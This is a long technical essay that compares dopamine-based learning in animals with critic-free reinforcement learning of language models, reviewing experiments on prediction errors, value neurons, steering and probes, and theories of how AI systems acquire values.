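*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, a set of three experiments by Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), bears more directly on secondary reinforcement. If a burst of dopamine is a TD error, a cue just before an artificial burst should gain value. The researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats were learning which events go together. The cues did not gain value. Instead, the rats learned what each cue led to, whether food or another neutral cue.

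A critic in Barto's sense predicts a single number. If a signal also helps an animal learn which sound follows which, it is closer to the signal a language model gets in pretraining, where the model predicts every token and no token counts as a reward.

### Preferences in the human striatum

This leaves open how the brain learns actions. Li and Daw (2011), in *Signals in Human Striatum Are Appropriate for Policy Update Rather than Value Prediction*, had people choose between two options and then showed them what each had paid. A person learning the value of each option would have to compare its payment with what they had expected from it, while a person learning only which option to prefer could compare the two payments and ignore expectations.

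Brain scans fit the simpler comparison better. Activity in the striatum rose with the money people won and fell with the money the other choice would have paid, but it didn't depend on how much they had expected. The missed payment served as the baseline, much as the other responses to a prompt do in GRPO. However, people seldom find out what the other choice would have paid, and the brain may need a learned expectation when they don't.

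Colas, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain*, reported results more compatible with a critic. Participants moved through a series of situations toward a possible payment, sometimes choosing and sometimes just watching. This separated errors about the value of a situation, which a critic would produce, from errors about the value of a particular action. The scans showed signals for errors about situations in the substantia nigra, which contains many of the midbrain's dopamine neurons, and in both the upper and lower striatum. Signals for errors about actions also appeared throughout the striatum.

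A combination of an actor, a critic and a learner of action values best explained the choices of 35 participants. But every learner considered used some kind of value estimate or a model of the task. The study is therefore evidence that more than one kind of value is present during learning, but it doesn't show whether a critic-free learner would have explained the choices equally well. Scans also measure blood flow, which is only an indirect sign of dopamine neuron activity.

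### How a synapse could follow REINFORCE

A synapse can't calculate its own effect on the outcome the way a computer calculates the effect of each weight in a language model. But if each neuron behaves partly at random, Williams's rule needs little information.

Suppose a model neuron fires with probability p, which depends on the weighted sum of its inputs through an S-shaped logistic curve. Let y be 1 if the neuron fires and 0 if it doesn't, and let x be the activity of one of its inputs. The slope of the log-probability of what the neuron did, with respect to that input's weight, is (y − p)x. The REINFORCE update is therefore

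Δw = α(r − b)(y − p)x

x is available at the synapse, y − p is available in the receiving neuron, and r − b can be a single number broadcast to every synapse. Neuroscientists call this a *three-factor rule*.

Suppose the neuron fires with probability p = 0.3, its input is active with x = 1, and the reward exceeds the baseline by 0.5. The weight increases by 0.35α if the neuron fired and decreases by 0.15α if it didn't. If the neuron has no influence on the reward, these changes cancel on average, because 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.7 × 0.15. If firing makes reward more likely, the weight grows on average. The rule uses no critic, and a neuron's update requires no information about what the other neurons did.

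Rewards usually arrive after the neuron has fired, so the synapse has to store (y − p)x for a while. It could do so with an *eligibility trace*, a temporary mark that fades unless a reward signal turns it into a lasting change. Seung (2003), in *Learning in Spiking Neural Networks by Reinforcement of Stochastic Synaptic Transmission*, showed that the randomness could come from the synapses themselves, which often fail to release their transmitter. In his model, these "hedonistic" synapses become more likely to release transmitter if reward follows a release and less likely if reward follows a failure.

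The method has two drawbacks. Learning is noisy because each synapse has only a small effect on the reward, and countless others vary at the same time. Traces also fade. One recent model uses a time constant of half a second, which leaves only 5% of a trace after 1.5 seconds. An animal that relied on traces alone would presumably struggle to link an action to a reward that comes minutes later. Critic-free training of language models avoids the fading problem because the computer keeps a perfect record of every token until the score arrives.

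Birdsong is a natural place to look for such a REINFORCE-like rule. A young zebra finch learns to copy an adult's song by practicing a great deal, and it gets no food for a good attempt. One area of its forebrain adds random variation to the song, which the rule needs. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) cite evidence in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* that dopamine activity during song learning tracks errors in performance. The broadcast number would then measure how well the bird had just sung, compared with some standard of its own.

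The striatum also has the components of a three-factor rule, but they don't combine as easily as the equation suggests. Some of its output neurons promote actions and others suppress them. Connections to the promoting neurons strengthen when dopamine rises, and connections to the suppressing neurons strengthen when it falls. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that in older models this produces the wrong result. Suppose a mouse goes left and gets a puff of air. The suppressing neurons active at that moment are the ones that stopped it from going right. The fall in dopamine strengthens the connections to those neurons, so the mouse becomes more likely to go left again.

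They propose that a copy of the chosen action returns to the striatum after the choice and activates both the neurons that promote that action and the ones that suppress it. If the animal went left, a fall in dopamine then weakens the promotion of going left and strengthens its suppression. Recordings from freely moving mice supported the prediction that the two kinds of neuron are active together. The synapse's second factor therefore has to reflect the action the animal took. In Williams's rule, the random firing of a single neuron provides this automatically.

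### An error or a learning rate?

Coddington and colleagues made the most direct comparison of value learning with critic-free learning. Nine thirsty mice heard a tone and received a drop of sweetened water a second after the tone ended. The water came whatever they did, but they got better at collecting it. At first they took about a second or more to reach the drop, but with practice they started licking before it arrived and reacted faster when it did.

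The researchers fitted two simple models with the same number of adjustable parameters to each mouse's licking. One learned values through TD errors, and the other was a version of REINFORCE whose baseline was a running average of recent performance. REINFORCE fit significantly better, and its fit depended less on the exact parameter values. But it may have had an advantage because it learned from how long the mouse took to collect each drop, which varied from trial to trial, while the TD model learned from the water, which was always the same.

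They then built a larger model, with a network of 50 units, to work out what dopamine might contribute. The rule for its internal weights is roughly

Δw = β × α × (R − b) × e

where R measures performance, b is a running average, e is the eligibility trace and β is the dopamine signal. Dopamine is always positive here. It sets how much the animal learns from a trial, while R − b determines the direction. In the standard account, dopamine would itself be the signed error.

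The recordings gave a first hint that this might be right. Mice with larger dopamine responses to water in the first 100 trials were slower to collect it 600 trials later, with a correlation of 0.81 between the early response and the final delay. If dopamine were the error that drives learning, mice with more of it should learn better. In the model, mice that are very sensitive to the arrival of water produce more dopamine and react strongly to the water, but they learn less about preparing for it. Still, the correlation comes from nine animals and doesn't show that dopamine caused the difference.

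So the researchers used light to activate dopamine neurons as the water arrived, just strongly enough to double the natural response. In five mice they did this only on trials when the mouse had licked in advance, and in six others only when it hadn't. The first five mice licked less in advance and the other six licked more, whereas someone who thinks of dopamine as a reward would expect the first five to lick more.

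This result makes sense if the extra dopamine raises the learning rate. A mouse that has prepared well can hardly do better than expected, so its errors on those trials tend to be negative. If the error is −0.2, doubling the learning rate has the same effect as an error of −0.4, and the mouse learns to prepare less. If the extra dopamine had instead added 0.5 to the error, the total would have been +0.3 and the mouse would have learned to prepare more. On trials without early licking, the errors tend to be positive, so a higher learning rate makes the mouse learn to prepare more.

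When the researchers stimulated the neurons three to five times more strongly than a natural reward does, the result reversed, and extra dopamine on trials with early licking led to more licking, as if it were a positive error. In another experiment, about 750 pairings of a flash of light with natural-sized stimulation produced no dopamine response to the flash, while strong stimulation did. Many laboratories use the stronger stimulation, so some of the evidence that dopamine acts as a teaching error may come from dopamine levels that rewards don't normally produce.

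The silencing experiment that Nasser and colleagues describe is harder to dismiss. If dopamine only set a learning rate, silencing it while rats ate food they expected should not have weakened their response to the cues, but it did. A study by Weixing Pan from Dudman's laboratory also reports that stimulation at the time of reward can create and maintain reward seeking, even at natural levels, although stimulation in place of a cue does not. In Coddington and colleagues' own mice, extra dopamine at the tone had no effect on licking in the same trial, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that phasic dopamine directly drives such licking.

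The new account is also incomplete, because it needs something to carry R − b and the researchers leave the circuit mechanisms for others to test. They suggest that the brain may run policy learning and value learning side by side, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did.

### Learning to repeat yourself

Some dopamine neurons seem to have little to do with reward. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) studied the tail of the striatum in mice that had to go left or right depending on whether they heard mostly high or mostly low tones. Dopamine there rose when a mouse moved toward the side opposite the recording site. It didn't respond to the tones or to rewards that were larger or smaller than usual.

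The response shrank as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers allowed for changes in how the mice moved. It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar tone and the mouse made the same movement. This pattern fits an *action prediction error*, which is the action taken minus the action predicted. If a mouse goes left on 90% of trials with a certain tone, another left turn after that tone gives an error of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, while a left turn after an unfamiliar sound might give an error of 0.5.

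Stimulation showed that the signal can drive learning. When the researchers boosted dopamine in the tail of the striatum during movements to one side, the mice gradually chose that side more often for similar sounds. They didn't choose it more often on the stimulated trials, and they didn't seek out places where they had received the stimulation. So the signal made them repeat an action, apparently without making it pleasant.

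A mouse can't learn which action is correct from such a signal alone. Let q be how often the mouse goes left after a tone and p how often the brain predicts that it will. The average error is q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p. This is zero once the prediction matches the habit, whether or not the habit is correct, so a mouse that starts by guessing learns only how often it guesses each side. In simulations by Greenstreet and colleagues, a system that learned only from action prediction errors stayed at chance.

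In the REINFORCE rule, y − p is also an action minus its predicted probability. When a neuron or a language model learns from its own choices, the predicted probability p equals the actual probability q, so y − p averages zero and the reward gives learning its direction. In the tail of the striatum, the direction comes from a separate, reward-driven circuit. Once that circuit makes the mouse go left on 70% of trials, q − p is positive until p rises to 70%. In the simulations, an actor and critic learned the task first, and the system that learns by predicting actions then sped up learning and took over.

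The mice showed signs of the same handover. Switching off the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training but began to disrupt choices consistently once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time. Destroying the dopamine supply to this region before training slowed learning and lowered final performance.

Lindsey and colleagues reached the related conclusion, from theory, that a circuit that learns from actions chosen by other parts of the brain needs a dopamine signal that combines a reward-prediction error with a form of action prediction error. They found a key sign of this mixture in recordings from the outer part of the upper striatum. If both groups are right, an experienced animal may perform a task through connections that never received a reward signal of their own, although a critic helped train the behaviour those connections copied.

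### Is learning without a critic "value-free"?

These results have contributed to a debate about whether values exist in the brain at all. Many researchers who study decisions think that people assign each option a number on a common scale and choose the option with the highest. *Value-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bennett, Niv and Langdon, 2021) proposed policy learning as a minimal model of reward-driven behaviour that doesn't need such numbers. *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) cited policy-gradient methods as proof that a learner can choose well without assigning values to options.

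Their case rests on the fact that a trained policy specifies how often to choose each option, but not what each option is worth. In rock, paper, scissors, the best strategy is to play each move a third of the time, and that fraction doesn't measure a move's value. Similarly, with enough training, a policy-gradient learner will nearly always choose an option worth 10 whether the alternative is worth 9 or 1, so its final choices don't show how much it would lose by switching.

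Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, thinks this overlooks how the policy was learned. During training, the learner adds up the rewards that follow its actions, whether from food or safety, and uses the total to decide which actions to strengthen and by how much. He argues that this total does everything a common currency should do, but during learning rather than at the moment of choice. He adds that an optimal policy does convey something about value, since it identifies the actions that maximize value.

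Sripada is right that critic-free learning needs a single scale. Someone training a language model to be both accurate and polite has to decide how much accuracy to trade for politeness, and that decision shapes the model even if the model never represents it. But REINFORCE can learn from rewards already received, without the estimate of future rewards that a value function provides. Sripada's argument therefore shows that policy-gradient learning depends on reward as a common measure, but it gives no reason to think that the learner has a value function.

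Much of the disagreement is about the word "value". Both sides accept that a policy-gradient learner doesn't compare stored values when it acts. The factual question is how often people do. Sripada cites brain-imaging studies in which activity in the ventral striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex rises with the expected value of food, money and social rewards. This activity also predicts what people choose. These findings suggest that some human choices involve stored values, though others could still come from a trained policy.

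He also explains how a person could choose between two such systems when they disagree. If one system rates option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a learned policy simply favours B, their outputs aren't on the same scale. The person could still estimate which system gives better results in such situations and follow that one. There is good evidence that people weigh accuracy against effort in this way, but this is another use of value estimates, one that a policy-gradient method doesn't provide.

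### The brain side of the comparison

A comparison between critic-free training and "the brain" therefore has to specify which part of the brain and which kind of learning. On both the TD account and its main rival, brains learn to predict reward, whereas a method such as GRPO has no learned prediction of reward. But the brain may not use a learned prediction to train every action. The way a mouse learns to collect water faster may be closer to REINFORCE with a running average than to Barto's actor and critic, and habits in the tail of the striatum seem to develop through repetition.

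At least some animal habits may not need a critic to maintain them. This weakens the argument that animals acquire stable habits and preferences because they have a critic, and that language models can't because they lack one. It would also be rash to conclude that language models learn as mice do, since the evidence for REINFORCE in mammals comes mostly from small groups of mice doing one simple task.

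For theories about values, the uncertainty matters most in secondary reinforcement. Animals can clearly learn to work for things that predict reward, but it is unclear whether natural bursts of dopamine cause this learning by passing value back from each moment to the one before. Strong artificial bursts can make a cue produce its own dopamine response, but bursts matched to a natural reward didn't do so in the experiment that used them.

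## Do language models form value estimates anyway?

Critic-free training leaves out the separate network that predicts reward, but a language model could still learn to predict reward in its own layers. Researchers might be able to decode this prediction from the model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as they process text. The model might also use the prediction when it chooses what to write, which is the fifth claim of the dopamine analogy. And the prediction might help change the model's weights, as dopamine seems to change synapses. Each possibility needs separate evidence, because the model may not use a prediction that researchers can decode, and even a prediction that guides its choices may play no part in training.

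### Decoding expected reward

Researchers usually look for such information with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict some quantity from activations. A successful probe doesn't prove that the language model computed the quantity. As *Before the Choice* (2026) points out, the activations may only encode related facts, or the probe may itself have learned to compute the quantity. For example, a probe could estimate the chance of a correct answer from the length of the question, because longer questions tend to be harder.

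Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect more than this. In an idealized form of reinforcement learning that rewards randomness as well as high scores, the best policy satisfies

log π(a) = (Q(a) − V)/τ

where Q(a) is roughly the reward to expect after writing token a, V is the value of the current situation, and τ sets how random the policy is. If Q is 0.8 for one token and 0.6 for another, and τ is 0.1, the first token is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. The probabilities therefore reflect how the tokens compare. But V cancels out of the comparison, so a model could assign the same probabilities in a problem it nearly always solves and in one it nearly always fails. The equation makes it plausible that a good policy contains information about value, but it doesn't require the model to represent V, and real language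 models don't satisfy it exactly.

Xu and his co-authors looked for V in the hidden state, the list of a few thousand numbers that a layer produces at each token. They call each number a neuron. Their probe was a two-layer network that estimated value from one layer's hidden state. They trained it to minimize the TD errors along each response, with a final reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This training changed only the probe's weights, not the language model's.

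They then ranked the neurons by the total size of the weights connecting them to the probe and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The probe's predictions barely got worse even when less than 1% of the neurons in a layer remained. They call the remaining neurons *value neurons*.

Accuracy here means how often the estimate was higher for a problem the model went on to solve than for one it failed, so guessing would give 50%. Before the model had written anything, the value neurons averaged 67% across four models and two benchmarks. The models' stated confidence reached only 52%, but the length of the question reached 62%, and for the smallest model it beat the value neurons on both benchmarks. Much of the early signal may therefore reflect how hard the question looks. At the end of a response, the value neurons' accuracy was mostly above 80%.

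### Switching off the value neurons

Xu and colleagues next set the value neurons to zero, one layer at a time, in Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained with GRPO. They tested it on MATH500, a set of competition problems, on which the unmodified model scored 75.2%. The table shows the model's score in percent after they zeroed 1% of a layer's neurons, chosen in different ways. Wanda is an existing method for finding the important parts of a network.

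| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Neurons chosen by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 73.4 |

Zeroing the random neurons left the average score at about 74.6%. Zeroing the neurons that a similar probe used to predict the next token also had no effect. In layer 2, zeroing the value neurons lowered scores on two other reasoning benchmarks by 16 and 40 points, but on two tests of factual recall, one score rose and the other fell, each by only 3 or 4 points.

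These neurons clearly matter for solving problems, but it's less clear that this is because they carry a value estimate. A model that lost neurons it needed for arithmetic would also do worse at maths. Reasoning also takes many more tokens than recalling a fact, so even nonspecific damage could hurt it more. If the damage caused a fatal mistake at 0.3% of tokens, a ten-token answer would avoid such a mistake 97% of the time and a 300-token solution only 41%. The factual recall tests also covered layer 2, not layer 5, where the model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems.

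Xu and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary. They warn that a probe trained on other responses might select different neurons, and that the selected neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations. Four controls targeting unusually large or influential activations and weights lowered the MATH500 score by at most 9.4 points in layer 2, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons, so large activations probably don't explain the whole drop. They also haven't tested models with more than 32 billion parameters, or tasks such as open-ended writing where rewards are hard to obtain.

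### Do the estimates guide choices?

A more direct test is to raise or lower the supposed estimate and see whether the model behaves as if its prospects had changed. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey ran this test on Qwen3-8B in *The Value Axis* (2026). They identified a direction in the model's activations, which is a pattern across many neurons, that tracked whether the model's current approach was likely to succeed. The pattern was stronger when the model expressed confidence and weaker when it was backtracking. It also distinguished correct from corrupted code.

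Artificially increasing activity along the direction, a technique called *steering*, made the model correct itself less and explain less. Decreasing it made the model backtrack and explore more. A system that used its expected success to decide whether to persist would behave this way.

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov found a similar direction in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026). They trained models to navigate a maze of emoji in which one emoji brought a reward and another a penalty. The activation patterns for rewarded and penalized paths were nearly opposite. When steered with the penalty pattern on tasks unrelated to the maze, the model became less confident, refused more requests, and interrupted its own calculations with repeated doubts.

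The fifth claim of the dopamine analogy is that a system compares the values of the things it could do. The philosopher Iwan Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, notes that the maze experiments don't show separate values for different options. He suggests that the model might work more simply, keeping a single estimate and switching strategy when it falls below some threshold.

Gilg and colleagues came closer to showing a comparison in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). They gave two models many choices between pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a piece of fiction, and used the choices to score how much each model preferred each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's score from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. Steering Gemma-3-27B along the probe's direction could make it choose a task it would otherwise have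 rejected. Iwan Williams considers this the strongest evidence so far that a language model has a common scale of value that drives its choices.

However, steering had no such effect on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, and removing the direction from Gemma's activations hardly changed its ordinary choices. Steering can therefore change Gemma's choices, but they don't seem to depend on this direction normally. Gemma may have other copies of the information, or it may choose mostly by other means.

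The probe's scores also differ from expected reward in training. They come from the model's own choices, and a model can prefer fiction to maths even if it would earn the same reward for both. So there is some evidence that internal evaluations affect what language models do, but little evidence that the models choose by predicting training reward.

### Signals that predate reinforcement learning

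If these signals depended on reinforcement learning, models that haven't gone through it should lack them. Xu and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B, before reinforcement learning, with SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero, which other developers had made from it using reinforcement learning. They trained a separate probe for each model and counted the top 1% of neurons in each layer as value neurons. About 44% of the base model's value neurons were also value neurons in SimpleRL-Zoo, and about 45% were in PPO-Zero, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

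This suggests that much of the information is already present before reinforcement learning, and that different kinds of training preserve it about equally well. But the two later models inherited most of their structure from the base model, so a probe for some unrelated quantity might also find similar neurons in all three.

The maze experiments provide separate evidence. Han and colleagues used the patterns they had found in maze-trained models to steer models that had not been trained on the maze. The effects on confidence, refusal and backtracking were the same. Most of these effects also remained when the researchers taught the maze by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, instead of reinforcement learning. They concluded that reinforcement learning had used an existing representation of how well things were going.

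Pretraining could plausibly produce such a representation without a critic or even a reward. People write down failed attempts as well as successful ones, and a model that can detect when a calculation has gone wrong will be better at predicting when the next sentence begins with "Wait".

Later training can still change what raises the estimate. Jiang and colleagues trained a model with direct preference optimization, a critic-free method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When the training favoured responses containing a certain word, activity along the value direction rose after the model used that word, and the model then acted more confidently.

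This resembles secondary reinforcement, since something that accompanied reward has acquired a kind of value. In Barto's scheme, though, the acquired value also strengthens the actions that led to it. Direct preference optimization has no term for the model's internal estimate, so a rise in that estimate wouldn't by itself strengthen the earlier tokens. A model can therefore represent a word as a good sign without any process that makes the word reinforcing.

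### Learning through activity

A language model can also learn from rewards within a prompt, although its weights stay fixed. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B a simple text game. The model chose left or right to reach one of two places, then chose left or right again to get a reward. The first choice never brought a reward, so the model had to connect it to the later reward. Llama played 100 runs of 30 rounds each, with random moves for the first seven rounds, and often found the best route. A smaller version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance.

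Llama's choices fitted a TD learner better than a learner that considered only immediate rewards. To find out why, the researchers trained *sparse autoencoders*, networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few features at a time. One feature, from the 34th of Llama's 80 blocks of layers, correlated at 0.58 with the TD errors of their simulated learner, so those errors account for only about a third of the feature's variation. But setting this feature to zero made Llama play worse and less like a TD learner. Zeroing a feature unrelated to the TD error did not make its play less like a TD learner's.

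A repeat of the test used a grid in which Llama had to predict another learner's moves. Some features had correlations of at least 0.75, and zeroing four of them made the predictions much worse. Llama also had TD-like features in a task with no rewards, where it only had to predict the next item in a sequence. These features seem to track errors in predicting events as well as reward, as some dopamine responses in rats do.

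A network can learn this way in a single pass. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a proof that, with suitable weights, each layer of a simplified transformer performs one round of TD updates on the examples in the prompt. If the prompt described the earlier example of a cue, a delay and a reward, the first layer could raise the estimate for the delay and the second layer could raise the estimate for the cue. Value would move back from the reward one layer at a time instead of one trial at a time, and the estimates would exist only in the activations.

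The proof shows only that a transformer could work like this. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang, 2025) reports a different method in a transformer trained on navigation tasks inspired by rodent experiments. The model stored intermediate results as it processed its past experience and looked them up when it had to decide. This strategy matched neither standard value learning nor standard planning. So the TD-like features in Llama may not be typical of how transformers learn from rewards in a prompt.

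Jane Wang, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for the brain in *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System* (2018). In their theory, dopamine slowly adjusts the connections of a network centred on the prefrontal cortex while an animal practises many related tasks. The network also receives information about recent actions and rewards. Eventually, it can learn which option gives the most reward in a new task through changes in its activity, without further changes to its connections. They demonstrated this with artificial networks that kept adapting to new tasks after the researchers froze their weights.

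In both Wang and colleagues' simulations and Llama, slow training produces a network that can learn quickly through its activity. Wang and colleagues trained their network with rewards and a critic, whereas Llama's ability seems to come largely from predicting text. Researchers therefore can't tell from a TD error in a model's activity whether a TD error trained the model.

### Reading an error and learning from it

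The distinction also applies to what Xu and colleagues call *dopamine neurons*. They divided responses into paragraphs and estimated the value at the end of each from fresh continuations, as *VinePPO* did. They took the change in value from one paragraph to the next as the TD error and trained a second probe to predict it, using only paragraphs where the value changed by more than 0.3.

Again, a small share of the neurons was enough. In the examples shown, neuron 1517 of layer 5 spiked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. The overall fit was weaker than these examples suggest. Across all layers of one model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged 0.28, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

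Dopamine matters to the standard account because it changes synapses, but these neurons have no corresponding role. If neuron 1517 spiked at one step of a correct response and dipped at another, GRPO would still give both steps the same advantage. The neuron affects training only as any other neuron does, by influencing which tokens the model writes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the name is an analogy and doesn't imply a biological correspondence.

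A developer can use the decoded signal to improve a model's responses without changing its weights. Xu and colleagues had models write four candidates for each paragraph and kept the one that the dopamine probe scored highest. Average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for a random choice.

In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) went further and trained models with a decoded value estimate. Their method, POISE, has the model answer each prompt twice. A linear probe predicts the average reward for that prompt from the model's activations and measures of how uncertain the model was about its tokens. This prediction serves as the baseline.

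A baseline mustn't depend on the response it is used to evaluate, so the probe can't read that response's own activations. POISE therefore uses the activations from the first response to set the baseline for the second, and vice versa. The probe learns from the actual reward of the other response, so there is no bootstrapping.

In tests on two models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, POISE outperformed DAPO with the same computing budget. The probe also predicted rewards about as well as a separate critic the size of the language model. POISE uses a learned value function in its update, so it is no longer critic-free, but most of the information in that function was already in the policy. Using that information as a teaching signal required an addition to the training code.

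### Is critic-free training value-free?

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, argue that critic-free training uses value information even without such an addition. During training, the backward pass calculates how each part of the network affected the training objective. The paper compares the signal in this calculation with the *value gradient*, which is how much the expected reward would change if the current state changed slightly.

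Suppose a learner turns a dial to position a, which is an intended position μ plus random noise, and receives a reward of 3a. REINFORCE uses only the reward, not the formula, but its average update to μ is exactly 3, the slope of the reward. Asadulaev and colleagues extend this to a series of steps. If every step is smooth and the randomness enters as added noise, a calculation that runs backward through the series gives an unbiased estimate of the value gradient at each step. In their view, critic-free training resembles this calculation on average, which would explain how GRPO can assign credit over long responses.

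Language models don't meet the smoothness condition. A model can't write a token halfway between "7" and "8", and a program that marks answers right or wrong has no slope. The backward pass therefore can't go through the choice of a token. Asadulaev and colleagues reply that it can go around, because a transformer's attention layers let later tokens draw directly on earlier activations. They also derive a limit on what this detour misses at each token:

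C√(H/log N)

where N is the size of the vocabulary, C is a constant that depends on the network, and H is the *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the token. A pretrained model is nearly certain of most tokens, so they expect the loss to be small.

The limit shrinks slowly as the model becomes more certain, though. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, it is about 0.25C when the model gives two tokens a 50% probability each, and still 0.07C when it gives them 99% and 1%. Errors at different tokens can also add up over a long response. More importantly, the approximation is worst where the model is uncertain, which is where it could have written something else and where credit assignment matters most. If the model were certain of every token, all the responses to a prompt would be identical and GRPO would learn nothing.

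At each token, the signal in GRPO's backward pass is the response's advantage multiplied by the effect of a small change in activations on the log-probability of the text that followed. This is also different from value. In a correct response, the signal therefore reinforces even a mistake that the model later fixed.

The proof also has a gap, because it multiplies each token's advantage by a reward for that token, which GRPO doesn't do. When the only reward comes at the end, this product is zero for every earlier token, so the formula would give those tokens no update. The broader claim doesn't depend on this step, since under the smoothness assumptions both REINFORCE and the backward calculation estimate the slope of expected reward.

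In that sense, Asadulaev and colleagues are right that critic-free training still involves value, because on average REINFORCE moves the weights in the direction that raises expected reward, which is the value of the prompt. But this has been true of REINFORCE since 1992, and it doesn't give the trainer a forecast to bootstrap from or the model an estimate to use.

The experiment can't settle whether the backward pass helps with credit assignment. It applied GRPO to versions of a small model, OLMo-2 1B, saved at 20 points during pretraining, and the theory predicted fairly well which versions would improve most, with a rank correlation of about 0.60. But the task was to copy one of four labels, and the reward was the probability the model gave to the right label, which is smooth. The answer was a single token, so there were no earlier steps to credit or blame.

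## Which theories of how AI systems acquire values depend on a critic?

Several theories about the values of AI systems borrow from neuroscience. Some depend on a learned predictor of reward (a critic), which GRPO doesn't have. Others assume only that reward changes the learner, which is true with or without a critic.

### Preferences as a critic's estimates

According to the theory that depends most on a critic, preferences are the critic's estimates of future reward. On this view, people value friendship or freedom because a circuit in the brain has learned to predict reward from them. The neuroscientist Read Montague, who wrote the 1997 dopamine paper with Schultz and Dayan, defended a version of the idea in a popular book in 2006, and some AI safety researchers have since been drawn to it.

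1. *A brain circuit learns to predict reward, and dopamine carries its errors.* This needs a learned predictor and, in the standard account, moment-by-moment errors.
2. *In people, the circuit also gives value to abstract ideas and subgoals*, such as freedom or finishing one part of a computer program. Predictors of reward have to become reinforcing for this to work.
3. *People use these estimates when they plan.* They picture an outcome and the critic rates it, so learned values have to play a part in choosing as well as in learning.
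4. *Preferences are therefore mostly the critic's ratings.*

Most of the evidence is for the first step, and it comes from animals that predict rewards a few seconds ahead. The circuit may handle more than food and drink, because monkeys' dopamine neurons fire when the animal is about to find out how much water is coming, even though finding out doesn't change the amount. But researchers have no comparable data on people thinking about something as abstract as freedom.

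The theory appeals to safety researchers because it suggests a way to shape an AI system's values. If one set of weights rated whatever the system was thinking about, developers could prompt the system to think about human flourishing and then raise the rating.

One objection is that some values are stored in the policy rather than the critic. Heroin would probably excite the reward system of anyone who tried it, yet most people don't want it. Their aversion may come from the policy, which a lifetime of other rewards has shaped. If so, someone who could read only the reward circuitry would get their values wrong.

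Defenders of the theory reply that people who avoid heroin are usually thinking ahead to withdrawal and stealing to pay for the next dose, and that the critic rates these consequences very badly. Both sides accept that the critic trained the actor, but they disagree about which of the two makes a given decision. The answer affects whether developers could control behaviour by editing the critic. If the aversion is in the actor, such an edit would not change behaviour until further learning had updated the actor.

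Another worry is that a critic that responds to ideas would reward daydreaming. The TD error may limit this. Suppose that picturing a meal raises the value estimate from 0 to 0.5, which produces an error of +0.5 and encourages the daydream. When the daydream ends without food, the error is −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of picturing a meal falls to 0.25 the next time. This works only if the critic can distinguish imagining a meal from planning to eat one, and sceptics doubt that it could learn to make this kind of distinction for every abstract idea.

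Little of the theory transfers to language models. GRPO produces no separate set of ratings for a developer to read or edit. Using PPO, which does train a critic, wouldn't help much, because a chatbot normally picks its tokens without it. The nearest equivalents are internal signals like the one Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey found, which affects whether a model persists or backtracks. Turning that signal up would make a model more confident, but wouldn't necessarily make it care more about human flourishing.

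### Byrnes's brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes also makes a value function central, but focuses more on where its values come from. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he traces all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, to innate rewards. His argument depends on different parts of the dopamine account at different points.

| Premise | What it needs |
|---|---|
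| The cortex learns a model of the world by predicting what the senses will report | nothing from the dopamine account |
| The hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate rewards and penalties, such as for eating when hungry or feeling pain | learning from outcomes |
| A value function learns from these rewards and extends them to whatever leads to reward | a learned predictor; predictors of reward becoming reinforcing |
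| People carry out plans that the value function rates highly | learned values consulted when choosing |
| Future AI will work in a similar way, with a reward function that programmers write | all of the above |

Byrnes supports the second premise with a thought experiment about MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games by planning ahead. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and would never start fighting for justice. He also points to small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, parenting and sociability. The MuZero case shows that this kind of learner needs some reward before it can have aims. It is weaker evidence that innate rewards account for every human aim, and some researchers doubt that such rewards can explain the fear of death or the wish for one's children to succeed.

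Byrnes's theory depends less on how the disputes about dopamine are resolved than it might seem. Even if brains learn to predict reward by looking backward from it, as ANCCR proposes, people could still acquire desires from innate rewards. It would be a bigger problem for the theory if people rarely used learned values to make choices.

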